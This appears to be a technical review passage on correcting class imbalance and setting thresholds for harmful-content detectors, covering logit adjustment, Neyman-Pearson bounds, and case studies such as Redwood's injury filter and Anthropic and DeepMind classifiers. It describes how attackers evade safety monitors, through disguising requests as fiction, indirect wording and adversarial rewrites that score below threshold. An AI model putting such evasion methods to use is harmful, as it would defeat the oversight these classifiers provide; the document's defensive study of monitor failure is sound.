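Weighting the loss changes the log-odds by a predictable amount as well. Take an input whose true probability of harm is *η*, and let the harmful class have weight *w*. If the network predicts a probability *q*, its expected loss on this input is

−*wη* ln *q* − (1 − *η*) ln(1 − *q*)

Setting the slope to zero gives the best prediction:

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *w* × *η*/(1 − *η*)

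The ideal log-odds are therefore the true ones plus ln *w*. Menon and colleagues describe training with a weighted loss as equivalent to training with the ordinary loss on data with different base rates. In data that is 10% harmful, a weight of 9 on the harmful class has the same effect as an even split. A developer who used that weight would have to subtract a further ln 9, or 2.20, bringing the total correction for the example to −9.21.

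This calculation assumes that the network reaches the ideal prediction. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the influence of class weights faded as training went on, so subtracting the full ln *w* from a network trained for a long time could overcorrect. It is safer to fit the constant on held-out data with a known mix of classes, so that the average predicted probability matches the observed frequency.

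### Rebalancing in clinical risk models

Medical risk prediction is a direct test of this arithmetic, because doctors need accurate risk estimates as well as a good ranking. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant from the patient's age, the tumour's size and the number of small growths on it. Of the 2,695 tumours in the training data, 518 were malignant. They compared models trained on the original data with models trained on data balanced in three ways: dropping benign cases, repeating malignant ones, and using SMOTE, which creates artificial malignant cases in between real ones.

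The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing. The measure of calibration was the constant that had to be added to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. It was close to zero without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it, so the rebalanced models greatly overstated the risk of cancer. By Bayes' rule, evening out 518 malignant and 2,177 benign cases should raise all log-odds by ln(2,177/518), or 1.44, which is nearly the size of the correction needed.

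At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model without rebalancing caught only about 30% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign tumours. Lowering its threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect as rebalancing. The rebalanced models and the model with the lowered threshold all caught between 69% and 75% of the cancers and wrongly flagged between 22% and 26% of the benign tumours.

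The miscalibration matters when doctors use predicted risk to decide whom to treat. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated each model's net benefit, which credits correct treatments and subtracts unnecessary ones, weighted according to the risk threshold for treatment. When doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk of 30% or more, the rebalanced models had a lower net benefit than treating nobody.

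Simulations in 24 settings, with 2,000 runs of each, showed the same pattern. When 1% of cases were positive, rebalancing shifted the typical log-odds by at least 4.5; the predicted shift was 4.6. Rebalancing never improved the median AUROC, and dropping cases from the more common class often made it worse, most of all when there were few cases and many predictors. Refitting the constant on the original data corrected the average predicted risk, but this extra step only undoes the harm from rebalancing.

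These models had 3 to 24 predictors and learned no features, so their results apply more to a final layer or a probe than to training a whole network. But a probe has thousands of inputs, so weighting could change its ranking more. Results vary more for more flexible methods. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a 2026 paper on deaths after heart surgery, cites a clinical study in which resampling seemed to improve the ranking for some machine-learning methods but often left them overpredicting.

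### Correcting afterwards or in the loss

Menon and colleagues compared the post-hoc correction with the logit-adjusted loss, which adds ln P_train(*y*) to each score during training only. The table gives the balanced error in percent, averaged over five runs. In the tuned versions, the researchers multiplied the correction by the factor that worked best.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist |
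|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 27.16 | 61.64 | 53.11 | 38.66 |
| Normalised weights, tuned | 21.50 | 58.76 | 49.37 | 34.10 |
| Post-hoc adjustment | 22.60 | 58.24 | 49.66 | 33.98 |
| Post-hoc adjustment, tuned | 19.08 | 57.90 | 49.56 | 33.80 |
| Logit-adjusted loss | 22.33 | 56.11 | 48.89 | 33.64 |

Without any tuning, the post-hoc correction achieves 94% of the gain from the loss on CIFAR-10, 93% on iNaturalist and 82% on ImageNet-LT. The loss is clearly ahead only on CIFAR-100, by about two points. With a larger network trained for longer on iNaturalist, its lead shrank to 0.03 points (30.12 against 30.15, where lower is better), and the tuned post-hoc version beat both at 29.74.

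Menon and colleagues explain why the gap is small. Fitting a network with the adjusted loss is mathematically the same as fitting an ordinary one and subtracting the correction afterwards. If the training problem has a single best solution, as logistic regression does, both methods find it. A deep network has many solutions, and the added constants can change which one training finds. The adjusted loss therefore has no advantage for a probe on frozen features, as long as the penalty on large weights excludes the bias.

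The logit-adjusted loss does not reliably improve the ranking in pretrained networks either. In Dong and Zhong's cell-type benchmark, the area under the precision-recall curve for rare types was 0.700 with the logit-adjusted loss and 0.712 with the ordinary one. The logit-adjusted loss had the worst average position of the six losses when they were ranked by macro F1 across nine combinations of network and dataset.

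Kang and colleagues' method, normalising the weights, also does well in the table and slightly outperforms post-hoc adjustment on ImageNet-LT. But it works only if common classes have longer weight vectors than rare ones. Menon and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum. When they trained the same networks with Adam, another common optimiser, the length of the vectors was either unrelated to class frequency or greater for rare classes, and normalising did not help. This matters in practice because developers often fine-tune pretrained models with Adam or a variant of it, as Dong and Zhong did. Normalising also cannot raise a rare class with a negative score above a class with a positive one, because dividing a negative score by a positive number leaves it negative. Logit adjustment can, because it adds to or subtracts from the scores.

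### Correcting twice

A developer should correct for the base rate only once. A network trained with the logit-adjusted loss already gives scores as if the classes were equally common, so subtracting the logarithms of the class frequencies after training would distort them. Menon and colleagues prove that, with two classes, combining full inverse-frequency weights with the full adjustment in the loss does not minimize balanced error, even with unlimited data. The developer can split the correction between the weights and the added constant if the two parts add up to the right total.

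In the data that is 10% harmful, for example, class-balanced sampling raises the log-odds by 2.20. A developer who then applies post-hoc adjustment with the original class frequencies raises them by another 2.20. The scores would then suit a service where 90% of messages are harmful. Terven and colleagues also corrected for class imbalance twice when they combined class-balanced batches with an adjusted loss, which made a network better at rare scenes than at common ones.

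Developers can make the same mistake with costs. Suppose a developer gives harmful examples a weight of 1,000 because a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and later sets the threshold at 1/1,001 for the same reason. The detector now behaves as if a miss were as bad as a million false alarms.

A second correction does not double count if it removes only the bias left by the first. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, average a network's predicted probabilities over a dataset to find the base rates it has in effect learned, and correct for those instead of the class frequencies. When they applied this correction after training with an adjusted loss, accuracy on the most imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 rose from 80.8% to 85.8% for one version of the network, but the gain on CIFAR-100 was 0.2 points or less. A developer who is unsure how many corrections a classifier already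 contains can check for remaining bias by comparing its average prediction on held-out data with the actual share of harmful messages there.

### Scores that are not calibrated

The derivation assumed that scores equal the true log-probabilities in the training mix. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues point out that no real network achieves this, and that the correction requires at least calibrated scores. Suppose a detector is overconfident and its scores are twice the true log-odds. A message with a score of 5 then has true log-odds of 2.5 on the training scale. Subtracting 7.01 from 5 gives a 12% chance of harm, while subtracting it from 2.5 gives 1.1%. The developer therefore has to calibrate the scores before shifting them.

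The tuning used in some rows of the table partly addresses this. Multiplying the correction by a number *τ* gives the same decisions as dividing all scores by *τ* and then applying the plain correction, so a value above 1 compensates for overconfidence. On CIFAR-10, tuning lowered the balanced error by 3.5 points, but this gain is somewhat optimistic because Menon and colleagues report the result for the best possible value of *τ*.

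Dividing all scores by one number can't correct errors that differ between classes. Zhu and colleagues averaged the predictions of ordinarily trained networks over the networks' training images. On CIFAR-100, with 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest, the average probability given to a rare class was 72% below its actual frequency. On ImageNet-LT, it was 13% below. Subtracting the logarithm of the class frequency would leave part of this bias. Bhat and colleagues got better results by correcting with the learned base rates than with class frequencies on every version of CIFAR they tried, by about one point at the highest imbalance and 0.1 to 0.2 points at the lowest.

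Sanchez Aimar and colleagues found that networks trained with the adjusted loss were still poorly calibrated. They improved the calibration with mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup suits this purpose because it leaves the overall frequency of each class unchanged, so the correction stays the same size.

A detector's calibration matters most near its threshold. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold in the example is 0.53 on the training scale, and the developer can check calibration there using a test set with plenty of harmful messages. The threshold rises to 0.999 if a miss is as bad as one false alarm, and the developer then needs to know whether the classifier can distinguish a 99.9% chance from a 99% chance.

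### Attackers who change what harm looks like

The correction replaces P_train(*y*) and leaves P(*x* | *y*) alone. It therefore assumes that only the number of harmful messages differs between training and use, and that harmful messages look the same in both, as do benign ones. Elkan states this assumption explicitly. If it fails, the true log-odds are

corrected log-odds + ln[P_use(*x* | harmful) / P_train(*x* | harmful)] − ln[P_use(*x* | benign) / P_train(*x* | benign)]

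Correcting scores for a new base rate assumes that the mix of messages within each class hasn't changed. The equivalent assumption is often reasonable in medicine, because a tumour's appearance doesn't depend on how doctors diagnose it. It is less reasonable for safety classifiers, because people who want a harmful answer reword their requests and keep the wordings that get past the classifier. The correction then needs extra terms that depend on the message.

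Suppose one in 1,000 harmful training messages was disguised as a scene from a novel. After someone recommends this on a forum, one in ten harmful messages uses the disguise, while harmless requests for scenes stay as common as before. The odds that such a message is harmful are now 100 times what the classifier estimates. A scene with a corrected probability of 0.0002 has a true probability of about 0.02, but the detector lets it through because 0.0002 is below the threshold of 0.001.

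Raising all scores by ln 100, or 4.6, would be right only for the scenes. The ranking has also become worse because attackers have switched from high-scoring to low-scoring wording, and adding a constant to every score cannot restore it. The total number of attacks may not have changed, in which case re-estimating the base rate in use would not reveal the problem.

Developers can break the assumption themselves through their choice of benign data. Elkan notes that changing the number of negative examples must not change the distribution within them. A developer who discards easy benign messages and keeps those that resemble attacks may get better features, but the training data will then contain a far larger share of harmless lookalikes than real traffic does. The classifier will underestimate the risk of messages that look like attacks, and correcting for the base rate will not fix that.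 The developer then needs to recalibrate on a random sample of real traffic, which contains very few harmful messages.

### What a guarantee in the limit is worth

Menon and colleagues' main theoretical argument for logit adjustment is that it is consistent, meaning that it reaches the lowest possible balanced error given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025) object in *Balancing the Scales* that such a guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and only if the choice of classifier is unrestricted. It therefore doesn't apply to developers who train a linear probe on a hundred harmful messages.

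Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, bound how far the balanced error can be from its best value when the training loss is a given distance from its own best value. For the logit-adjusted loss, the bound grows in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the frequency of the rarest class. For a family of class-weighted losses, it grows in proportion to 1/√*p*. When one message in 10,000 is harmful, these factors are 10,000 and 100.

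The difference is hard to interpret because the weighted losses multiply the loss on a rare example by 1/*p*, so a given distance from the optimum doesn't mean the same thing for both families. The bounds also describe the worst case, and they did not predict the results of Cortes and colleagues' experiments. The standard class-weighted loss belongs to the family with the better bound, yet its balanced error on CIFAR-100 was 62.2%, compared with 61.5% for plain training and 56.2% for the logit-adjusted loss. Their two new losses did better, at 54.0% and 53.7%, but both have extra settings to tune, and the comparison includes no post-hoc adjustment.

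Cortes and colleagues also construct a case where the classifier that minimises the logit-adjusted loss doesn't have the lowest balanced error, however much data there is. The case has two classes, one with a frequency of one in eight, and a linear classifier whose weights have a fixed size. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* reaches the related conclusion that if a model can represent the true probabilities, fitting it normally and moving the threshold is optimal with enough data. If it can't, the best model depends on the misclassification costs, and weighting the loss during training is preferable. When a linear probe can't fit the log-odds well everywhere, the loss weights influence where it is wrong, which is a sound reason to try a weighted probe alongside an unweighted one.

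*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, a 2021 analysis of linear classifiers, proves that adding constants to the scores in the loss stops working when training continues well past zero errors, for the same reason that class weights stop working. Multiplying the scores by a different number for each class still has an effect, but it can harm the rare classes early in training.

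Theoretical and empirical results also differ on how strong the correction should be. Cortes and colleagues prove that the logit-adjusted loss is consistent only when the correction's multiplier is exactly 1. Zhu and colleagues found that a different multiplier gave higher average recall on most of their datasets. On Places-LT, raising it from 1.1 to 1.6 increased recall on rare classes from 20.4% to 29.4% and lowered it on common classes from 35.5% to 31.2%. The average over all classes stayed between 29.6% and 30.7%, so raising the multiplier mostly shifted recall from common classes to rare ones.

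In a two-class detector, the strength of a post-hoc correction makes no difference once the developer sets the threshold on held-out data, because changing the multiplier shifts every score by the same amount. The objections to consistency still matter for changes to the training loss, which can alter how the detector ranks examples.

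## Setting and testing a threshold with few dangerous examples

Elkan's cost rule gives a sound threshold only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate and the developer can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A developer who is unsure of either can instead set a limit on the false-positive rate, the share of benign messages that the classifier flags, and use the lowest threshold that stays within it. This requires only benign examples, which are plentiful, but the developer still needs dangerous ones afterwards to measure how many the classifier catches.

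### From a budget to a threshold

Suppose the service with a million messages a day can handle about 1,000 false alarms a day, a budget of 0.1%. The developer freezes the classifier and scores 10,000 fresh benign messages, picked at random from real traffic. The budget allows ten flags among them, so the developer sets the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score. The developer then scores a separate set of dangerous messages and counts how many reach the threshold.

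The threshold has to be set on benign messages the network didn't train on, because a network tends to give benign training examples lower scores than new ones. A threshold set on training examples would be too low and would flag too much real traffic. Similarly, a network tends to give dangerous training examples higher scores than new ones, so recall measured on them would look too high.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, applied this procedure to seven monitors, setting each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. Karne then measured recall on 647 harmful requests, each written in three ways with the same intent, from indirect to blunt. At the same threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. Recall at a given threshold therefore depends on how the requests are worded, and testing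 only on blunt requests overestimates recall against people who choose their words carefully.

Some classifiers can't use the whole budget because they give only a few distinct scores. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two general-purpose language models for the probability that an e-mail was phishing. They tested the answers on legitimate e-mails and on bad ones, a mix of phishing and spam. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different answers and GPT-4o only 10. With a budget of 1%, the threshold for GPT-4o flagged just 0.1% of legitimate e-mails and caught 56% of the bad ones. A looser threshold caught 89% but exceeded the budget by flagging 1.5% of legitimate e-mails. Averaging three randomly varied answers per e-mail gave 105 distinct scores and raised the share of bad e-mails caught to 73%, with 0.5% of legitimate e-mails flagged.

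### Keeping to the budget with high probability

A threshold that meets the false-positive limit on one sample of benign messages often exceeds it on the next. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed this with 1,000 artificial datasets, each with about 500 benign cases. For each dataset, they set a threshold that flagged at most 5% of its benign cases. Only about half of the thresholds had a false-positive rate below 5% in the population the data came from. Averaging the rate over five parts of the data, as in cross-validation, did not help.

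Their remedy is a form of Neyman-Pearson classification. As in hypothesis testing, the aim is to keep one kind of error below a fixed limit, *α*, and make the other as rare as possible. Because the developer sees only a sample, the true error rate could still exceed *α*, so Tong and colleagues add a second limit, *δ*, on the probability that it does.

The method holds *n* benign examples back from training, sorts their scores from lowest to highest and puts the threshold at the *k*-th score. The classifier flags new messages that score higher. To see how often this goes wrong, let *c* be the score that exactly a share *α* of all benign traffic exceeds. The threshold is too low only if the *k*-th score lies below *c*, which means that at least *k* of the *n* examples scored below *c*. Each example does so with probability 1 − *α*, so the chance of exceeding the budget is at most

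*v*(*k*) = sum over *j* from *k* to *n* of C(*n*, *j*) × (1 − *α*)^*j* × *α*^(*n* − *j*)

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* of *n* examples. The developer uses the smallest *k* for which *v*(*k*) is at most *δ*. The formula works for any classifier that gives scores, provided the examples are drawn independently from the traffic the classifier will run on.

The strictest threshold is the highest benign score, for which *v*(*n*) = (1 − *α*)^*n*. The method therefore needs at least ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*) benign examples. With *δ* = 5%, that is 59 examples for *α* = 5% and 2,995 for *α* = 0.1%. The table compares the plain rule with the Neyman-Pearson rule for *α* = 0.1% and *δ* = 5%.

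| Benign examples | Flags under the plain rule | Chance that the plain rule exceeds the budget | Flags under the Neyman-Pearson rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 74% | no valid threshold |
| 3,000 | 3 | 65% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 58% | 4 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 53% | 83 |

With 1,000 benign messages, the plain rule sets the threshold just above the second-highest score, so only one message in the sample is flagged. In 95% of such samples, the true false-positive rate would lie between about 0.02% and 0.56%. The service planned for 1,000 false alarms a day but could get between about 240 and 5,600. With 100,000 messages, the two rules set nearly the same threshold, so a developer with plenty of benign traffic gives up little recall for the guarantee.

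Bista and colleagues used conformal prediction, which needs fewer examples but gives a weaker guarantee. It flags a message only if

(1 + number of benign examples scoring at least as high) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Setting the threshold this way keeps the false-positive rate within the budget on average across many possible samples, but doesn't ensure a high probability of doing so for the developer's own sample. A 0.1% budget needs only 999 benign examples. But with 1,000 examples, the threshold is the highest benign score, and the true rate still has a 37% chance of exceeding the budget. Bista and colleagues also saw this variation with a fine-tuned BERT and a 1% budget. The false-positive rate averaged 0.6% with either 100 or 1,000 benign examples, but its standard deviation across samples was 0.6 percentage points with 100 and 0.2 with 1,000.

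For Claude's scores, a threshold chosen on validation data flagged 4.0% of legitimate test e-mails, despite a budget of 1%. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, but it also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. The validation data had 1,705 legitimate e-mails, too many for chance alone to explain a rate four times the budget. Differences between the datasets or the handling of tied scores probably contributed, so the comparison overstates how much the conformal rule itself helps.

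More general bounds are too loose for small budgets. One in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) adds a margin of √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*m*)) to the intended rate, where *m* is the number of benign examples. With 10,000 examples and a *δ* of 5%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, 14 times the budget in the example. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 points would take 1.8 million examples.

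Wrong labels push the threshold in the other direction. If one in 1,000 examples labelled benign is actually dangerous and scores high, these mislabelled examples use up the whole 0.1% budget. The threshold then ends up above the scores of many dangerous messages, so the classifier stays within the budget but misses those messages. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) uses estimates of the labelling errors to choose a lower threshold. When only a handful of examples determine the threshold, the developer can also reread the highest-scoring ones and correct any wrong labels.

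### Benign examples from the wrong source

Guarantees of this kind don't cover traffic that differs from the sample. Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts, typically so that a monitor flagged about 1% of them. At the same thresholds, monitors flagged 30% to 40% of harmless prompts reworded to look alarming. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) similarly reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Even switching to a different e-mail archive can raise the false-positive rate. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate e-mails from the company Enron and tested it on those from SpamAssassin, a public spam-filter collection, the rate was 2.1% instead of 1%.

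The effect of alarming but harmless prompts on the false-positive rate depends on how common they are. If they make up 1% of benign traffic and the classifier flags a third of them, they add about 0.33 percentage points to the rate, more than three times a 0.1% limit. A random sample of the service's own traffic includes them in the right proportion, so a threshold set on that sample accounts for them. A public collection of chatbot prompts may contain far fewer or far more. Even if the overall rate is low, most false alarms may fall on one group, such as nurses or security researchers, so the developer should check their messages separately.

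### How many dangerous examples a test needs

Suppose a classifier catches all *n* dangerous messages in a test. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. With 100 dangerous messages and no misses, the true miss rate could still be 3%. The table gives this limit for several test set sizes, along with the 95% interval for recall if the classifier catches 80% of the messages.

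| Dangerous examples | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | Recall interval after catching 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 56% to 94% |
| 100 | 3% | 71% to 87% |
| 300 | 1% | 75% to 84% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 79% to 81% |

A developer who tests on 100 messages therefore can't tell a detector with 75% recall from one with 85%, unless they run both on the same messages and compare the results message by message. The table also assumes that the examples are independent. If the 100 messages are ten requests, each worded ten ways, the uncertainty is closer to that of a much smaller test.

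If one in 10,000 messages is dangerous, a developer who samples at random would have to label about 3 million messages to find 300 dangerous ones. Most developers instead write dangerous examples or collect them elsewhere, but then the interval applies to recall on messages like those, which may differ from what attackers send.

The developer can instead guarantee recall and accept whatever false-positive rate results. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* treats this as equivalent to limiting the false-positive rate with the labels swapped, so the same sample sizes apply. To guarantee 95% recall with 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 held-out dangerous messages and has to set the threshold low enough to catch them all. Guaranteeing 99% recall with the same confidence takes 299.

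Such a guarantee can cause many false alarms, because with the minimum number of examples the lowest-scoring one sets the threshold. Tong and colleagues tried the approach on forecasts of state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. They used half of the onsets to set the threshold. With their best method, a random forest, keeping the share of missed onsets below 20% with 90% confidence meant falsely flagging up to about 40% of the other observations. That rate would be unworkable for a detector that screens a million messages a day.

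A false-positive budget is therefore usually the better choice when dangerous examples are scarce. It also leaves all of them for training and testing, because the threshold is set using only harmless examples. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the guarantee depends only on the held-out examples of the protected class, which here is the harmless class. The size of the training set affects the other error, which here is the miss rate.

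### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so a classifier could catch no dangerous examples at those rates and still have an AUROC of 0.99. If the false-positive rate must stay below 0.1%, only a thousandth of the range is relevant.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested ShieldGemma, a publicly available safety classifier with nine billion parameters, on 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts. Its AUROC was 0.94, but its recall was only 30% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

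The breakdown by source suggests why. Two thirds of the benign prompts were ordinary instructions. Against these, ShieldGemma had an AUROC of about 0.99 and a recall of 80% to 95%, depending on the source of the harmful prompts. The remaining 250 came from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Against these, its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.86 and its recall was 15% to 31%. The overall AUROC averages over all benign prompts, so the ordinary instructions raise it. The 1% threshold depends only on the seven or eight benign prompts with the highest scores, and most of those probably came from XSTest.

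The 30% figure does not predict ShieldGemma's recall in use, because lookalikes probably make up less than a third of real traffic and a threshold based on seven or eight prompts is imprecise. Llorente-Saguer also set the threshold using the same benign prompts as the test, rather than a separate sample.

Still, other comparisons confirm that AUROC is a poor guide to recall at low false-positive rates. Llorente-Saguer fitted linear probes to 12 small language models, using 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts each time. One method took the direction from the average benign activation to the average harmful one. Another searched for the direction that most often ranked a harmful prompt above a benign one. Their average AUROCs were 0.975 and 0.982, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 71% and 80%. In the Gemma-3 family, moving a probe from the base model to the chat version gave an AUROC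 of 0.92 but recall of only 17.5%. A probe fitted to the chat version itself had an AUROC of 0.98 and recall of 75%.

A developer who chooses between two detectors by AUROC can even pick the one that misses more at the threshold in use. On Karne's indirect requests, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91, while gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that judges requests against a written policy, had 0.86. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe flagged 43% of the requests and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 59%.

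### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a filter that kept misses very rare by flagging a quarter of all harmless text. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model add one sentence to short passages of fan fiction. They trained a classifier to reject any sentence that introduced an injury, even one as minor as a bruise. When the classifier rejected a sentence, the language model tried again, up to 100 times.

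The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 snippets, each a three-sentence passage with its continuation. About 10% were injurious, compared with 2.4% in a random sample, because the researchers had searched for violent passages. One search rule matched "sliced" near a weapon but not near food. They also repeated injurious snippets up to five times in training. This seemed to improve performance in a preliminary experiment, but the gain was not statistically significant, so the project offers little support for resampling.

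Ziegler and colleagues chose the threshold by its effect on story quality. Paid raters compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, so a preference rate of 50% meant filtering did no harm. The researchers used the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48%. This gave thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021 for the four versions of the classifier.

At a threshold of 0.0018, the final version missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious snippets in the test set, a miss rate of 0.08% (95% interval about 0.01% to 0.3%). It also flagged about 25% of the harmless snippets. That many false alarms was acceptable because each one only required another attempt at the sentence. On the service with a million messages a day, the same rate would produce about 250,000 false alarms.

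To measure such a low miss rate, contractors labelled 100,033 random snippets at least twice each and found 2,447 injurious ones. All four versions missed two or three of these, so the test still couldn't show which was best. If only one snippet in 10,000 had been injurious, finding that many would have meant labelling about 24 million.

Training showed every injurious snippet five times, which multiplied the odds of injury in the training mix by five. If the scores were calibrated to that mix, the threshold of 0.0018 would correspond to a risk of one in 560 there, or odds of 0.0018 to 0.9982. Dividing those odds by five gives a probability of about 0.0004 on the original data. Adjusting the share of injurious snippets from 10% to 2.4% lowers the probability to about 0.00008, or one in 12,000.

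These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers repeated snippets up to five times, not always five, and their search for violent passages also changed what the snippets in each class looked like. They didn't need calibrated probabilities, because they judged each threshold by its measured effect on the stories.

The low miss rate did not extend to text that people had written to fool the filter. Contractors using a tool that suggested word changes needed an average of 13 minutes to get an injury past the first version and 26 minutes to get one past the last. Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), later reported in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team believed it had fallen well short of its goal. After the paper came out, a member of the team took about 40 minutes to write a passage that openly described an injury but scored 0.001, below the threshold.

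Lowering the threshold enough to catch that passage would have flagged more than a quarter of harmless snippets, and attackers could have looked for passages with even lower scores. The classifier had also learned little from the roughly 6,000 adversarial rewrites in its training data. Even with a threshold of 0.5, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of these rewrites harmless, although most of the rewrites the team collected were injurious. The team partly blamed the small size of its models.

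### Which examples to label next

In Redwood's project, the researchers trained 25 networks for each version and kept the one with the fewest misses at a strict threshold. The threshold therefore influenced their choice of network, whereas the case for separating feature learning from threshold setting assumes that the threshold can be set after training. During the project, the researchers and outside commenters also disagreed about whether the threshold should determine which new snippets people label for training.

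The team preferred to label snippets that the filter only just accepted. Labelling a rejected snippet can't uncover a miss, because a miss is a dangerous snippet that the filter accepted. If the filter accepts every snippet it scores as at least 99% likely to be safe, and its scores are calibrated, snippets scored at 99.1% are dangerous nine times as often as those scored at 99.9%.

One commenter objected that labels are most informative where the classifier is least certain, near 50%. A snippet either contains an injury or does not, so a middling score reflects the classifier's uncertainty rather than a mild injury. Resolving that uncertainty could help the classifier recognise injuries in general, including those in snippets it currently accepts. On average, a label provides one bit of information when the score is 50% and about 0.08 bits when it is 1%.

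Another commenter answered that only the filter's decisions matter. Suppose training lowers the probability of being safe that the filter assigns to an injurious snippet. A drop from 50% to 0% doesn't change the decision, because the filter already rejected the snippet, but a drop from 99.1% to 98.9% does if the threshold lies between those values, because the filter now rejects a snippet it used to accept.

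The two sides disagree mainly about how widely a new label affects the network's scores. If it slightly shifts the scores of similar snippets, labelling snippets that score near the threshold prevents the most errors. If it improves features that the network uses for all snippets, labelling snippets that score near 50% may prevent more errors, even when the threshold is far from 50%. On the first view, the developer can't train the features first and choose the threshold later, because the threshold determines which examples the network learns from. Moving the threshold afterwards would leave few labelled examples near the new one.

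Ziegler and colleagues tried a related idea, changing the loss instead of the choice of examples. The standard loss on an injurious snippet is −ln *q*, where *q* is the predicted probability of injury. Raising *q* from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by ln 2, and so does raising it from 50% to 100%. If the threshold is 2%, only the first change affects a decision. The team designed losses that put more emphasis on the threshold, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like the ordinary ones. This slightly favours keeping the threshold out of training, although the team collected no rigorous data and changed the loss rather than the examples.

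A developer with few dangerous examples can find more by first labelling messages that the classifier scores near 50%. If the scores are calibrated, about half of those messages will be dangerous. Near a threshold of one in 1,000, the developer would have to label about 1,000 messages to find one. Labels near the threshold become more useful once the classifier has enough dangerous examples to learn from, because the dangerous messages it still misses score below the threshold. Neither strategy produces a random sample of traffic, so the developer needs a separate random sample of benign messages to set the threshold.

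## How deployed harm detectors are trained and set

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed accounts of the detectors they built to keep their chatbots from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. They chose each detector's threshold after training, using harmless messages from real users, much as the research on imbalanced data recommends. But dangerous examples seem to make up a far larger share of each detector's training data than of real messages, because the developers wrote or collected them for training.

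Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, fine-tuned entire language models to recognise content about chemical weapons. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues combined such classifiers with a linear probe on a frozen Claude model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes for cyberattack requests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Each team measured misses on its own set of attacks, so the last row of the table does not show which detector is best.

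| | Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Anthropic's probe, 2026 | Google DeepMind's probe, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Fine-tuned | Frozen, from all layers | Frozen, from one middle layer |
| Final layer | Trained with the features | Linear | Small attention network |
| Dangerous examples | Synthetic | Synthetic | 1,969, mostly chosen by experts |
| Benign examples | Synthetic, plus text from contractors | Same method | 1,206 from traffic and Gemini's training data, plus harmless security questions |
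| Class weights in the loss | None | None | None |
| Data for the threshold | WildChat, OR-Bench and jailbreak attempts | WildChat | Traffic from another Google product, and attacks |
| False alarms | 0.38% extra refusals on real traffic | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts |
| Attacks missed | Under 5% | About 1.4% | 2% to 42%, depending on the kind |

### Training a whole network on written examples

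Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of topics that the classifier should block or allow. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers on these topics, and the researchers translated and reworded these to make more examples. They also added ordinary benign text. They left out some details for security reasons, and they do not report the ratio of harmful to benign examples.

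Adding the synthetic harmless examples to the general benign pool improved robustness by more than 40%. These examples covered everyday chemistry, unrelated harmless topics, and dangerous topics outside chemistry, such as forging an ID, which this classifier was supposed to ignore. Leaving out any of these groups made the classifiers worse. This partly answers the worry that a single "benign" label teaches a network too little, because a developer can choose benign examples that force it to learn finer distinctions. However, the researchers dropped the "benign" examples from their automated attack generator because they resembled forbidden content so closely that they were effectively mislabeled.

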